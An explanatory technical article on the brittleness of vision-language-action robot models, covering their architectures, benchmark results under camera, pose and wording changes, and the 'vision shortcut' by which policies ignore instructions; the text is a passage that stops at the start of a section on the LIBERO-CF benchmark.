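# Why robot foundation models are brittle: the coupling of language, perception and control

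## How does a robot model turn a sentence into movement?

A robot foundation model is a large neural network trained on many tasks, and often on many kinds of robot, so that one model can serve all of them. The most common kind today is the vision-language-action model, or VLA. It takes in images from the robot's cameras and a sentence such as "put the bowl on the plate", usually along with the robot's joint angles, and outputs a stream of motor commands. Researchers build VLAs on vision-language models (VLMs), networks that have already learned from web images and text to answer questions about pictures. They hope that what a VLM has learned about bowls and plates will help the robot move them.

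Vision-language-action models (VLAs) can use some knowledge that isn't in their robot training recordings. The newsletter Understanding AI describes a 2023 trial in which a Google robot moved a Coke can to a photograph of Taylor Swift, although she appeared nowhere in those recordings. But VLAs are also brittle. Models that succeed in more than 90% of trials on a standard test often fail once someone moves an object, shifts the camera or changes the request. Most proposed explanations concern how these models connect words, images and movements.

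### Learning by imitation

Almost every VLA starts with imitation learning, also called behavioral cloning. A person steers the robot through a task by remote control while software records the images, joint positions and commands, and an annotator attaches a sentence to the recording. *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023), the Google model that introduced the term VLA, used demonstrations collected with 13 robots over 17 months in an office kitchen. The sentence attached to each one consisted of a verb and one or more nouns. *OpenVLA* (2024), an open-source model, used 970,000 demonstrations from many laboratories.

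Training adjusts the network so that the recorded commands become more probable, given the recorded images and sentence. The rule that results is the robot's policy, written $\pi(a \mid v, l)$: the probability of action $a$ given what the cameras and joint sensors report, $v$, and the instruction, $l$. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, state the usual objective, which in this notation reads

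$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(v,\,l,\,a)\sim D}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid v, l)\big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $D$ for the collection of demonstrations. The formula has no term for whether the bowl reached the plate, and none for whether the words had any influence on the movement. Any policy that reproduces the recorded commands equally well scores equally well, whatever it relied on. Some developers add practice by trial and error afterwards, but imitation supplies most of the link between words and movements.

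### One network that emits action tokens

RT-2 treats movement as a kind of text. A language model takes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces new ones one at a time. If some tokens stand for movements, the model can control a robot in the same way.

In OpenVLA, for example, a vision encoder cuts the camera image into patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that summarizes that part of the scene. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports 256 patches. A small network, the projector, maps these vectors into the space in which the language model represents words. The patches and the tokens of "put the bowl on the plate" then form a single sequence, which passes through the layers of Llama 2, OpenVLA's backbone language model. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information between positions, so the vector at the word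 "bowl" can take in information from the patches that show the bowl. Training determines whether it does so in a way that helps the robot.

OpenVLA produces seven action tokens where a chatbot would produce the next word. Three set how far the gripper moves along each axis, three set how far it rotates, and one opens or closes it. These quantities are continuous, so OpenVLA divides the range of each into 256 bins and gives each bin a token. If sideways movements in the data mostly ran from 2 cm left to 2 cm right, one bin would be about 0.16 mm wide. The tokens replace the 256 least-used entries in Llama 2's vocabulary. One version of RT-2 also replaces the least-used entries in its own vocabulary, while the other uses ordinary integers and outputs strings such as "1 128 91 241 5 101 127". The movement numbers encode small displacements from the gripper's present position, although Understanding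 AI describes them as coordinates of a point in the room.

The robot makes its small movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the model runs again with the same sentence. OpenVLA receives one image each time and no record of earlier ones, as *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) notes. A simple task may take dozens of these cycles.

Speed was the obvious weakness of the early models. Smooth control requires about 50 commands a second, but the largest RT-2, with 55 billion parameters, ran at one to three cycles a second and OpenVLA at about six, so the robots moved in jerks.

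### A backbone with an action expert

The next design kept the VLM but used a second, smaller network to produce the commands. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) uses PaliGemma, an open VLM with 3 billion parameters, as the backbone and adds an "action expert" with 300 million. The inputs are two or three camera images, the sentence and the joint angles. The action expert uses the backbone's internal representations of the images and the sentence to generate 50 future commands together, as an "action chunk". At 50 commands a second, each chunk covers one second of movement.

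The action expert generates the chunk by flow matching, a relative of the diffusion methods behind image generators. During training, the software takes a demonstrated chunk $A$, draws random noise $\varepsilon$ of the same size, and mixes them in a proportion $\tau$ between 0 and 1. The network $u_\theta$ learns to predict the direction that leads from the noise to the demonstration:

$$A^{\tau} = \tau A + (1-\tau)\,\varepsilon, \qquad \min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert u_\theta(A^{\tau}, \tau, v, l) - (A - \varepsilon)\big\rVert^2$$

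At run time no demonstration exists. The model starts from pure noise and takes small steps of size $\delta$ in the predicted direction:

$$A^{\tau+\delta} = A^{\tau} + \delta\, u_\theta(A^{\tau}, \tau, v, l)$$

Take a single number in the chunk. If the noise is −0.4 and the demonstrated value is 0.8, the direction is 1.2, and ten steps of 0.12 lead from one to the other. (The π0 paper prints the target with the opposite sign, $\varepsilon - A$, which its own update rule contradicts; *GST-VLA* (2026) prints the consistent version.)

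Flow matching can handle tasks that demonstrators perform in different ways. Suppose half of them gripped a bowl by the left side of its rim and half by the right. A network trained to make a single prediction that minimizes squared error would aim between the two and close the gripper on air. Flow matching can end at either side, depending on the noise it started from. It also produces exact decimal values, whereas token models must choose a bin.

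The backbone processes the images and the sentence once per chunk, and only the action expert runs at each of the ten steps. *MambaAct* (2026) identifies this repetition as the main computational burden in generating actions. All ten refinements therefore use the same fixed summary of the scene and request. The model also doesn't need to restate the request in its own words. The models in *VLAFlow* (2026), for instance, generate no text while the robot moves.

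A VLM paired with a flow-matching action expert is now the standard design. *DiMaS* (2026) treats it as the generic form of a current VLA, and *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same shift from discrete tokens to continuous generation. The two parts vary in size and speed. In NVIDIA's *GR00T N1* (2025), a model for humanoid robots, the VLM runs 10 times a second, while the action expert delivers 120 commands a second in chunks of 16. The action expert in a later version, GR00T N1.6 (NVIDIA, 2025), has twice as many layers. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) justifies the division of labor on the grounds that the action expert can specialize in fine movement and the VLM can keep what it learned in pretraining.

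### A planner above a policy

Before VLAs, language models in robotics usually planned tasks but did not directly control the motors. Google Research (2023) describes one such system, PaLM-SayCan, in which a language model supplied knowledge about the task and the robot served as its "hands and eyes". When asked to clear a table, such a planner produces steps ("pick up the bowl", "put the bowl in the sink"), and a separate low-level policy carries out each one.

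Brohan and colleagues built RT-2 largely to address a weakness in this arrangement. The planner may have learned what a plate is from a billion web pages, but the controller that has to find the plate and reach it learned only from robot data. Planners are still in use, though. In Gemini Robotics 1.5 (Google DeepMind, 2025), a reasoning model passes each step to a VLA in plain language. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) presents its successor, which keeps that division.

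*Large VLM-based Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes planner systems from other designs by two features. People can interpret the planner's output, such as a subtask or a set of points in the image, and engineers can train the two levels independently. Some systems do not fit clearly into either group. π0.5 first writes a subtask in words and then generates movements for it. This resembles planning, but the same network does both steps.

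### Four senses of coupling

In all these designs, language, perception and control depend on one another, which is what "coupling" means here. Coupling can arise in four places, and it is useful to distinguish them because a remedy for one may not affect the others.

The coupling in the data comes from what people chose to record, so it exists before anyone trains a network. Suppose every recording from one table shows the bowl going onto the plate. Then the picture of the table predicts the sentence, and a policy that ignores the sentence, $\pi(a \mid v)$, fits those recordings just as well as one that uses it.

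Language and movement also depend on each other when they share weights. RT-2 uses all of its weights for both, which Brohan and colleagues count as an advantage because the model needs no layers that serve action alone. But a training step that improves a grasp then also changes weights that help to represent the word "plate". Developers differ on how much of this to allow. RT-2's training mixed web data with the robot data, which made the policy generalize better. GR00T N1 keeps the language part of its VLM frozen. In *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), the action expert reads everything in the backbone, but the designers stop the expert's gradients, the signals by which training changes weights, from reaching the backbone. The backbone still learns from robot data through its own task of predicting actions as tokens. Freezing everything is not an obvious solution, because the OpenVLA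 team found that it had to retrain the vision encoder to get good control. The team suspected that the pretrained encoder lacked fine spatial detail.

Then there is the interface, meaning what the action part can read. GR00T N1's action module takes its features from the twelfth layer of the language model, because a middle layer gave higher success rates and faster inference than the last one. Whatever the later layers work out never reaches the motors. The interface of π0.5 is narrower still. Its designers factor the policy into two parts,

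$$\pi(a, \hat{l} \mid v, l) = \pi(a \mid v, \hat{l})\;\pi(\hat{l} \mid v, l)$$

where $l$ is the user's request and $\hat{l}$ the subtask that the model writes. The movement depends on $\hat{l}$ and not on $l$. If the request is "put the bowl on the plate without spilling the soup" and the subtask comes out as "pick up the bowl", the soup has dropped out of the calculation, except insofar as the camera shows it. Words can also be too coarse to begin with. As Ai and colleagues point out, "open the fridge door" does not specify how to grasp the handle, and π0.7 can therefore take generated images of the desired near future as an additional input.

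The last place is the loop between acting and observing. Unlike a VLM answering a question about a photograph, a robot changes its own next input. If the gripper lands a centimeter too far left, it may push the bowl against the plate, and the next image shows an arrangement that no demonstrator produced. The policy's prediction for that image is less reliable, so the next movement is worse, and the errors compound. Careful demonstrations make this harder to fix because they contain few mistakes and therefore few examples of recovery. Partly for that reason, Black and colleagues first trained π0 on broad data of mixed quality. Action chunks reduce the number of separate decisions, but the robot acts on an old image until the chunk ends, which takes a full second if π0 runs all 50 commands. Many systems execute only the first part of each chunk and then compute a new one.

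Some of these dependencies can be present without the others. A planner and a policy that share no weights are still linked by the control loop, and they may also have a data problem if the policy learned from recordings in which the instruction could be guessed from the scene.

### What counts as brittle

A robot model is brittle if it succeeds much less often after a change that a competent person would handle easily. These changes come in two kinds, and the right response to one kind is wrong for the other.

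A nuisance change leaves the required action the same. Rewording the instruction as "Set the bowl down on the plate" is a nuisance change, and so is adding a new tablecloth. Moving the camera is too, because the bowl, the plate and the arm stay where they were, even though every pixel may differ. A counterfactual change makes a different action correct. Examples include changing the instruction to "Put the bowl on the stove" and swapping the bowl with a cup while keeping the instruction the same. Even sliding the bowl ten centimeters along the table is counterfactual, because the old movement would miss it. People tend to treat this as a small disturbance, probably because the task has the same name as before.

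A policy that ignores the instruction will pass every paraphrase test, because rewording can't affect it. High scores on these tests therefore don't show that the policy understands the words. Only a counterfactual test, which changes the instruction so that it calls for a different action, can show that. The same reasoning applies to training data. *GR00T N1* used video generators to continue the same starting image under different instructions, such as picking up a different object or putting it in a different place. This added 827 hours of synthetic video to 88 hours of recordings. In such data, the starting image alone doesn't determine the instruction.

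### The LIBERO benchmark

Much of the evidence on brittleness comes from variants of one simulated test, *LIBERO*. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) originally built it to study how robots learn tasks one after another without forgetting the earlier ones. Each of its 130 tasks has an instruction, a starting arrangement with some variation, and 50 demonstrations by human operators. A task counts as complete when a logical condition is met, for example that the bowl is on the plate.

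Work on VLAs usually reports results on four LIBERO suites of ten tasks each. In LIBERO-Spatial, the robot must always put a bowl on a plate, but the scene contains two identical bowls, and only their positions distinguish the right one. In LIBERO-Object, the robot picks up and places a different object in each task. LIBERO-Long has ten longer tasks from a mixed set of 100. In LIBERO-Goal, all ten tasks share the same objects in the same layout, and only the goal differs.

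Goal is therefore the most useful suite for testing whether a policy uses language. Its opening image is compatible with ten different instructions, so a policy that ignored the sentence would be expected to complete roughly one task in ten. The designs of the other suites don't guarantee this. But Goal tests policies on the same tasks as the demonstrations, so a policy only has to tell ten familiar sentences apart, which it can do without knowing what any word in them refers to. Liu and colleagues found that their policies did no better with an encoding of each task's description than with an encoding of the task's ID. Those policies were not VLAs, and they received the sentence as a ready-made vector from BERT, an older language model, so the result is little evidence of what a modern backbone can do with a sentence. It is better evidence that an arbitrary label could replace an instruction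 in LIBERO.

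## How much does performance fall when the words, the scene or the robot's starting pose change?

The standard LIBERO suites test a policy under nearly the same conditions as its demonstrations. To find out what happens when the conditions change, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, ran ten models on LIBERO tasks and altered one thing at a time. They made seven kinds of change:

- moving the third-person camera, which films the whole table
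- altering the arm's starting joint angles
- having a language model rewrite the instruction
- changing the lighting
- putting new textures on the walls and table
- blurring or fogging the images
- changing the layout, by adding unfamiliar objects or moving the target

The table gives success rates in percent for four of the ten models. OpenVLA-OFT is a retrained OpenVLA that outputs chunks of continuous actions and also receives images from a camera on the robot's wrist.

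| Model | Unchanged | Camera | Starting pose | Rewording | Lighting | Background | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 72.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 70.4 |

Averaged over all ten models, performance fell 62 points when the camera moved and 60 when the robot's starting pose changed. It fell 40 points with image noise, about 30 each with changes in lighting and layout, 25 with reworded instructions and 23 with a new background.

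Fei and colleagues then turned these changes into a public benchmark. They generated 14,000 altered tasks, removed those that all or most of their baseline models solved, and balanced the rest, leaving 10,030. Because of this filtering, the benchmark is better for comparing models than for estimating how often a robot would fail in practice.

### The camera and the starting pose

On average, the models performed about equally badly when the camera moved and when the robot's starting pose changed. Moving the camera is a nuisance change, but a new starting pose is counterfactual, because the movement that used to reach the bowl now ends somewhere else. In the failures that Fei and colleagues examined, the robot misjudged where the target was after the camera moved, and made errors in its path and final position after its starting pose changed.

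The camera scores also depend on whether a policy has a wrist camera. LIBERO-Plus moves only the third-person camera, so a policy with a wrist camera keeps one familiar view. OpenVLA-OFT scored 59.7% with its wrist camera and 16.8% without it. When Fei and colleagues replaced the third-person image with a black frame, three models still completed between 43% and 67% of tasks from the wrist view. For this reason, *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) treats the wrist view as a confound and masks it in training and testing. But a second view doesn't guarantee robustness, since π0 also takes more than one image and fell to 15.8%.

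*RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark with realistic rendering, shifted both the wrist camera and the external camera and found that policies tolerated changes to the external one much better. Successful runs mostly had the wrist camera close to its usual position. So OpenVLA-OFT would probably score below 59.7% if someone remounted all its cameras.

The layout score also combines the effects of adding distracting objects and moving the target. Five of the models, including π0, performed only slightly worse when Fei and colleagues added distractors, but much worse when they moved the target. These models could pick out the right object among distractors, as long as it was in its usual place.

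### Why the rewording score misleads

Rewording the instruction seems to lower performance less than many other changes, but a policy that ignores the instruction could also pass this test. Fei and colleagues therefore ran two more tests. In the first, they gave the models a blank instruction, and OpenVLA-OFT's success rate on the Object suite barely changed.

Fei and colleagues then replaced the target in both the instruction and the success condition and left the scene as it was. A robot that had learned to put the alphabet soup in the basket now had to fetch the butter, which was also on the table. Success dropped nearly to zero. In almost all the recordings they examined, the robot still carried out the original task. They concluded that the models tend to ignore language completely.

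That conclusion fits the Object suite but is too broad for LIBERO as a whole. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, gave policies a fluent instruction from a different task in the same suite, while the scene and the success condition stayed the same. A policy that still succeeds didn't need the instruction. From the success rates with the correct and the wrong instruction they computed a "language share":

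$$\text{language share} = \frac{s_{\text{correct}} - s_{\text{wrong}}}{s_{\text{correct}}}$$

For OpenVLA-OFT, the share was 2% on Object and 100% on Goal. On Object, the policy fetched the right item 96% of the time even when told the wrong name, presumably because the scene identifies the task. On Goal, where only the instruction identifies the task, every policy tested scored zero when given the wrong instruction. The original OpenVLA had a share of at least 97% on all four suites. These shares are upper bounds, because a wrong instruction can mislead a policy as well as fail to help it.

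If a paraphrase does no more harm than an instruction for the wrong task, it can't lower the success rate by more than the language share times the normal success rate. Li and colleagues' paraphrases measurably lowered the success rates of OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 only on the Goal suite, by 10.4 and 7.2 points respectively. The original OpenVLA lost between 15.6 and 38.0 points, depending on the suite.

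The LIBERO-Plus benchmark scores show the same split. With reworded instructions, OpenVLA-OFT completed 79.5% of tasks overall, but 99.0% of the Object tasks and only 53.2% of the Goal tasks. Fei and colleagues also report that blank instructions significantly hurt OpenVLA-OFT only on the Long suite. This is harder to reconcile with the scores, since a large loss would be expected on Goal too.

### Paraphrases where the instruction matters

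*LIBERO-Para* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026) tests models on 4,092 paraphrases of instructions taken only from LIBERO-Goal. It varies the wording of the action and the name of the object separately. For example, "Turn on the stove" might become "Fire up the stove" or "Turn on the cooktop". The success rates of all seven model configurations fell, by 22.8 to 51.9 percentage points. OpenVLA-OFT fell from 97.9% to 64.7% and π0.5 from 97.6% to 71.4%.

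Replacing an object's name with a synonym lowered success the most. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded on 90.0% of paraphrases that kept the object's name and 41.7% of those that used a synonym. Kim and colleagues suggest that the models match keywords instead of understanding what the words refer to. They note that training data often use one name for each object, and that a tabletop robot has so few possible actions that it can often guess the right one. Training on all four suites instead of Goal alone barely changed the loss (32.4 points against 33.2), so the added tasks did not teach the model more names.

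The headline losses are probably larger than an ordinary user's wording would cause. According to *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), 2,963 of the 4,092 paraphrases change both the action and the object, and only 259 change the object alone. Some, such as "The stove is still off", are hints that a person might not take as requests. Li and colleagues' paraphrases, which kept the object names, reduced OpenVLA-OFT's performance about a third as much on the same suite. But the models did badly with synonyms like "cooktop", which a competent person handles without noticing.

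Kim and colleagues also asked whether the robot was attempting the wrong task or failing at the right one. They compared the path of each failed attempt with the average successful path, and called a failure "planning-level" if it strayed further from that average than any success had. By this measure, between 79.5% and 95.5% of failures were planning-level. They interpreted this as a failure to identify the task, but a distant path doesn't prove that the robot went for the wrong object. *Meaning Reaches Object Choice but Not Completion* (2026) reports that under some rewordings a policy still chooses the right object but fails to complete the task.

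### Two changes at once

A real kitchen can have a moved camera and an unfamiliar starting pose on the same day. Fei and colleagues therefore tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 trials per condition. Write $s_{00}$ for the success rate with neither change, $s_{10}$ and $s_{01}$ for the rates with one of them, and $s_{11}$ for the rate with both. They divided each rate by the sum of all four, $S$, treated the results as a probability distribution and computed the covariance of the two changes among successful trials. This "compositionality gap" simplifies to

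$$\Delta = \frac{s_{11}}{S} - \frac{(s_{10}+s_{11})(s_{01}+s_{11})}{S^2} = \frac{s_{11}\,s_{00} - s_{10}\,s_{01}}{S^2}$$

The gap is zero when each change preserves the same fraction of successes whether or not the other is present. In this experiment, OpenVLA-OFT scored 57.3% with a moved camera and 39.1% with a new starting pose. Using 97.1% as the score with neither change, a zero gap would mean a score of $0.573 \times 0.391 / 0.971$, or 23.1%, with both. (The slightly different scores in the table above give 22.9%.) The actual score was 19.05%, so the gap is negative.

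They tested all 15 pairs of six changes, leaving out rewording because they thought its scores might be misleading. The joint score was below the multiplied prediction for every pair, and the shortfall was statistically significant for 12 of them. It was largest when a moved camera was combined with a new background, where the predicted score was 50.6% and the actual score was 37.7%.

Fei and colleagues interpret the negative gaps as a sign that the model's learned representations are entangled, so that changing one factor disturbs how the model represents another. They may be right, but the gaps are weak evidence of entanglement. Suppose a grasp tolerates an error of 1.5 cm, and each of two changes shifts the gripper 1 cm in the same direction. The grasp would succeed under either change alone but fail under both, even if the model represented the two factors entirely separately.

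Whether the gap is positive or negative also depends on the comparison. If the losses added instead of multiplying, the model would have lost 39.8 points to the camera change and 58.0 to the starting pose, leaving a success rate of zero. The observed 19.05% is better than that. The supplement to the 2026 version of *LIBERO-Plus* adds images of the model's attention, in which the gripper drops out of focus when both changes are present. These are more direct evidence about the model's representations, but they are only a few illustrative examples.

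Overall success rates also can't show which trials changed. Sawada and Kasahara (2026), in *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, tracked 400 combinations of task and starting arrangement. They applied six changes to each combination, including paraphrasing, first one at a time and then all together. For OpenVLA-OFT at medium severity, 13.5% of the combinations succeeded under each change alone but failed under all six together. Another 13.75% failed under at least one change alone but succeeded under all six together. The two groups almost exactly cancel out, so the overall rates look as though combining the changes had no effect of its own.

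Chance probably accounts for part of this, since six separate tests give a policy six opportunities to fail by bad luck. But a policy that passes every test of a single change may still fail when the changes are combined. For another model, VLA-JEPA, such failures made up 75% of all failures under mild combined changes.

### What more varied training repaired

Fei and colleagues also tried to fix the problem with more varied training data. They replayed LIBERO's recorded actions in altered simulations and kept the runs that still succeeded, which gave them over 20,000 trajectories. After further training on these, OpenVLA-OFT's overall score on the benchmark rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. Its score with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but its score with a new starting pose rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

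The new training data contained no new starting poses, so the results don't show that starting poses are a deeper problem. It also contained no moved targets, because Fei and colleagues didn't consider automatically generated trajectories for them reliable enough. Replaying old actions works when only the picture changes, but a new starting pose or target position requires new movements. The training viewpoints differed from the test viewpoints by only 5°, so the camera result shows that the network can learn to handle many viewpoints, but it is weaker evidence about viewpoints far from any it trained on.

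Training on varied instructions can also make a model robust to paraphrases. Li and colleagues retrained the original OpenVLA on its own Spatial demonstrations, replacing the ten instructions with 210 phrasings. Before retraining, paraphrased instructions lowered the model's performance by 38.0 points. Afterwards they caused no measurable drop, while a control model trained for just as long on the original instructions still lost 32.0 points. The retrained model also handled phrasings held back from training, and its language share stayed at 97%, so it hadn't become robust by ignoring the instruction. The extra training took about an hour.

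Retraining helped less with rewording in LIBERO-Plus. The retrained model reached only 55.1% on reworded Goal tasks, up from 47.6%, even though its new training data included about 4,000 trajectories with rewritten instructions. Some test instructions are close to riddles, such as one that calls a plate "the flat surface used for holding food".

### Scores in late 2026

Newer models do much better on LIBERO-Plus, even when they train only on the original LIBERO demonstrations. *ΔWAM* (October 2026) has one of the highest scores among models trained this way, 87.8% overall. It is a world-action model, a policy that also learns how the scene will develop, typically by predicting video. It succeeded in 96.2% of trials with new starting poses, compared with 6.6% for π0. It did worst when the camera viewpoint changed, succeeding in 60.9% of trials.

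Other recent models have the same weakness. *ZimaBlue* (2026), another world-action model, scored 86.7% overall but 58.1% with a moved camera. Training on the varied LIBERO-Plus data raised its camera score to 95.4% and its overall score to 92.0%. *StellaVLA* (2026), which takes a structured demonstration of the task as an extra input, scored 85.1%. The demonstration helped a great deal with moved cameras but hardly at all with changed layouts, where it no longer matched the scene.

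Models differ far more in robustness than in their ordinary scores. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026) reran six recent models and found that their average scores on standard LIBERO differed by at most 1.6 points. The gap between the highest and lowest scores was 14.6 points on LIBERO-Plus, averaged without the rewording tests, and 31.1 points on LIBERO-Para. When the robot started in a new pose, π0.5 kept 75.1% and GR00T N1.7 only 38.4%.

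Models also differ in which changes hurt them most. *Leap-VLA* (2026) did comparatively well with a moved camera (77.2%) and poorly under new lighting (53.5%), the reverse of most models. The small model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which separates language from control, fell to 9.8% when the camera moved. Architecture and training evidently matter a great deal, but these models differ in too many ways to show which choice is responsible.

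### Real robots

Performance can also fall sharply on real robots, but simulation is a poor predictor of which changes will cause this. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) reports that policies are usually found to be more sensitive to changes in the camera and starting positions than to changes in lighting and background. Tests on real robots don't consistently show this pattern.

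In a test described in the *LIBERO-Plus* supplement, a robot picked up cookies in 66.7% of unchanged trials. Success fell to 26.7% with a moved camera, 40.0% from a new starting pose and 46.7% with a reworded instruction. A new background, the mildest change in simulation, also lowered success to 26.7%. The description of the test doesn't identify the model or give the number of trials. Every average is a multiple of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 trials per condition, so differences of a few successes mean little.

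*Ego Guidance* (2026) tested π0.5 on two real-world tasks, moving a cucumber and handing over a flower, with ten trials of each per condition. Across both tasks, the robot succeeded 18 times under normal conditions, 12 under dim light with a flickering colored lamp, 9 with a checkered tablecloth and 7 with a similar object beside the target, such as a carrot next to the cucumber. In Wang and colleagues' simulated tests, the same model had scored over 95% with new lighting and with new backgrounds.

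The real-world changes may have been harsher, and each laboratory trained its own version of π0.5. Realistic graphics alone don't seem to remove the difference, because the policies in *RoboLab* also succeeded in 90 to 100% of trials when the lighting changed. The effect also depends on the task. The same tablecloth reduced successes on the flower task from nine to two, which is almost certainly not due to chance, while the drop from nine to seven on the cucumber task could be.

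Training for robustness can help outside simulation. Guo et al. (2026), in *On Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Model Against Multi-Modal Perturbations*, compared their method, RobustVLA, with π0 on a real arm under four types of change. With 25 demonstrations, RobustVLA's success rate was 65.6 percentage points higher, so π0 succeeded at most 34.4% of the time. With abundant demonstrations, the lead shrank to 30 points.

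## Why can a robot learn its tasks without listening to the instruction?

In Fei and colleagues' tests, a blank instruction barely affected OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO's Object suite, where the image alone is enough to identify the task. A policy that carries out the task it associates with the scene, regardless of the instruction, has learned a scene shortcut, which many papers call the vision shortcut.

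The shortcut comes from how people collect robot data. Setting up a scene takes time, so an operator typically arranges it once and then demonstrates the same task many times. In the recordings, a cabinet almost always appears with the instruction "open the cabinet", so a policy can learn to imitate the movements without using the instruction.

### How much the sentence can add

Information theory sets an upper limit on what the sentence can contribute. Let $H(l \mid v)$ be the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the picture, measured in bits and averaged over pictures:

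$$H(l \mid v) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{v} \sum_{l} p(l \mid v)\,\log_2 p(l \mid v)$$

If a scene always goes with the same instruction, the image leaves no uncertainty about the task. If the bowl at one table goes onto the plate in 95% of demonstrations and onto the stove in 5%, the image leaves 0.29 bits of uncertainty, which the instruction resolves. The opening image in LIBERO-Goal fits ten equally likely tasks, so it leaves $\log_2 10$, or 3.32 bits.

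The conditional mutual information $I(l; a \mid v)$ measures how much the instruction and the action reveal about each other, beyond what the picture already shows. It can be written in two ways:

$$I(l; a \mid v) = H(l \mid v) - H(l \mid a, v) = H(a \mid v) - H(a \mid v, l)$$

Since $H(l \mid a, v)$ can't be negative, the first form gives $I(l; a \mid v) \le H(l \mid v)$. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, use this inequality to explain why VLAs neglect their instructions. The second form connects it to training. Imitation learning minimizes the average of $-\log \pi$ for the recorded actions. The lowest value a policy can reach is $H(a \mid v, l)$ if it uses the sentence and $H(a \mid v)$ if it doesn't. If $H(l \mid v)$ is at most some small number $\varepsilon$, then, as Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, derive,

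$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VLA}} \;\le\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{VA}} \;\le\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{VLA}} + \varepsilon$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{VLA}}$ is the best possible loss with the sentence and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{VA}}$ the best possible loss from vision alone.

At the table with the 95/5 split, ignoring the instruction therefore adds at most 0.29 bits to the training loss. The best policy that ignores it copies the proportions in the data, so it puts the bowl on the plate 95% of the time regardless of the request. On the same mix of requests, it would attempt the right task 90.5% of the time ($0.95^2 + 0.05^2$), but when asked to put the bowl on the stove, it would attempt that only 5% of the time.

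These figures apply to the opening image, and the instruction matters even less after that. Xu and colleagues point out that each recording pairs many images with a single instruction. Most of those images show a task already under way. Once the gripper is carrying the bowl toward the stove, the instruction barely helps predict the next movement. Even in LIBERO-Goal, using the instruction therefore reduces the loss mainly in the first moments of each recording, and training averages the loss over all the images.

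None of this proves that a policy will ignore its instructions. If the image leaves some uncertainty about what to do, the best policy still uses the instruction. If it leaves none, using the instruction makes no difference to the loss. Lian and colleagues write that the vanishing mutual information prevents a model from learning to depend on language, but it only removes the incentive to do so. Xu and colleagues add that training is biased toward the vision-only policy because that policy is simpler. This is plausible, but they assume it rather than derive it.

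### Policies without instructions

Lian and colleagues measured how well a policy can perform from pictures alone. They trained a VLA with a Qwen3-VL backbone and a GR00T-style action expert, and masked every instruction. On RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen benchmark with 24 tasks, it succeeded in 44.6% of trials, compared with 47.8% for the same design trained with instructions.

That small gap combines larger ones in opposite directions. On the four tasks that start with an object on a plate, the policy without instructions averaged 42.0% and the one with instructions 58.5%. But on the six tasks that end with closing a drawer, cabinet or microwave, the policy without instructions did slightly better, at 54.0% against 50.3%.

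On LIBERO, Lian and colleagues' model nearly matched its normal performance on three suites but collapsed on Goal. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran a related test on released models that had been trained with instructions, removing the instruction only at test time. The table shows success rates in percent. With instructions, all four models scored between 85.2% and 98.8% on every suite.

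| Policy without an instruction | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model of Lian and colleagues, trained without instructions | 90.2 | 99.6 | 9.8 | 86.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, instruction removed at test time | 83.2 | 98.2 | 10.0 | 85.0 |
| π0.5, instruction removed at test time | 68.2 | 56.6 | 10.2 | 71.6 |
| π0, instruction removed at test time | 28.0 | 26.8 | 3.4 | 15.6 |

Without the instruction, three of the four models completed about one task in ten on Goal, as expected. The Spatial scores are more surprising, because the instruction is supposed to specify which of the two identical bowls to move. But each Spatial task has its own layout, which shows which bowl to move.

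Masking the instructions in training shows what a model can learn from the data without them, but an ordinary VLA, which is trained with instructions, may learn something different. Removing the instruction at test time does test an ordinary VLA, but an empty instruction is an unfamiliar input, so some of π0's failures may come from that unfamiliarity rather than from dependence on the words.

Lian and colleagues also trained on two large datasets of real-robot recordings, BridgeData V2 and Fractal, and tested in SimplerEnv, a simulator that imitates those setups. A vision-only policy, trained without instructions, reached a training loss of 0.13, compared with 0.08 for the full model, but its success rate in the simulator was close to zero. They consider this the key evidence for the shortcut. The result shows that a vision-only policy can fit its training data fairly well and then fail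 elsewhere. But their ordinary model succeeded in 55.2% of trials in the same simulator, so it had evidently learned something other than the vision-only policy.

### New requests in familiar scenes

A better test of whether an ordinary VLA has taken the shortcut is to request something new in a familiar scene. Fang and colleagues built a benchmark for this, LIBERO-CF, with 50 new but feasible tasks in LIBERO-style scenes. In some tasks, the requested object was only part of the background during training, and in others it wasn't in the training data at all. For both the requested task and the original one, the benchmark records whether the gripper touches the task's object and whether the robot completes the task.

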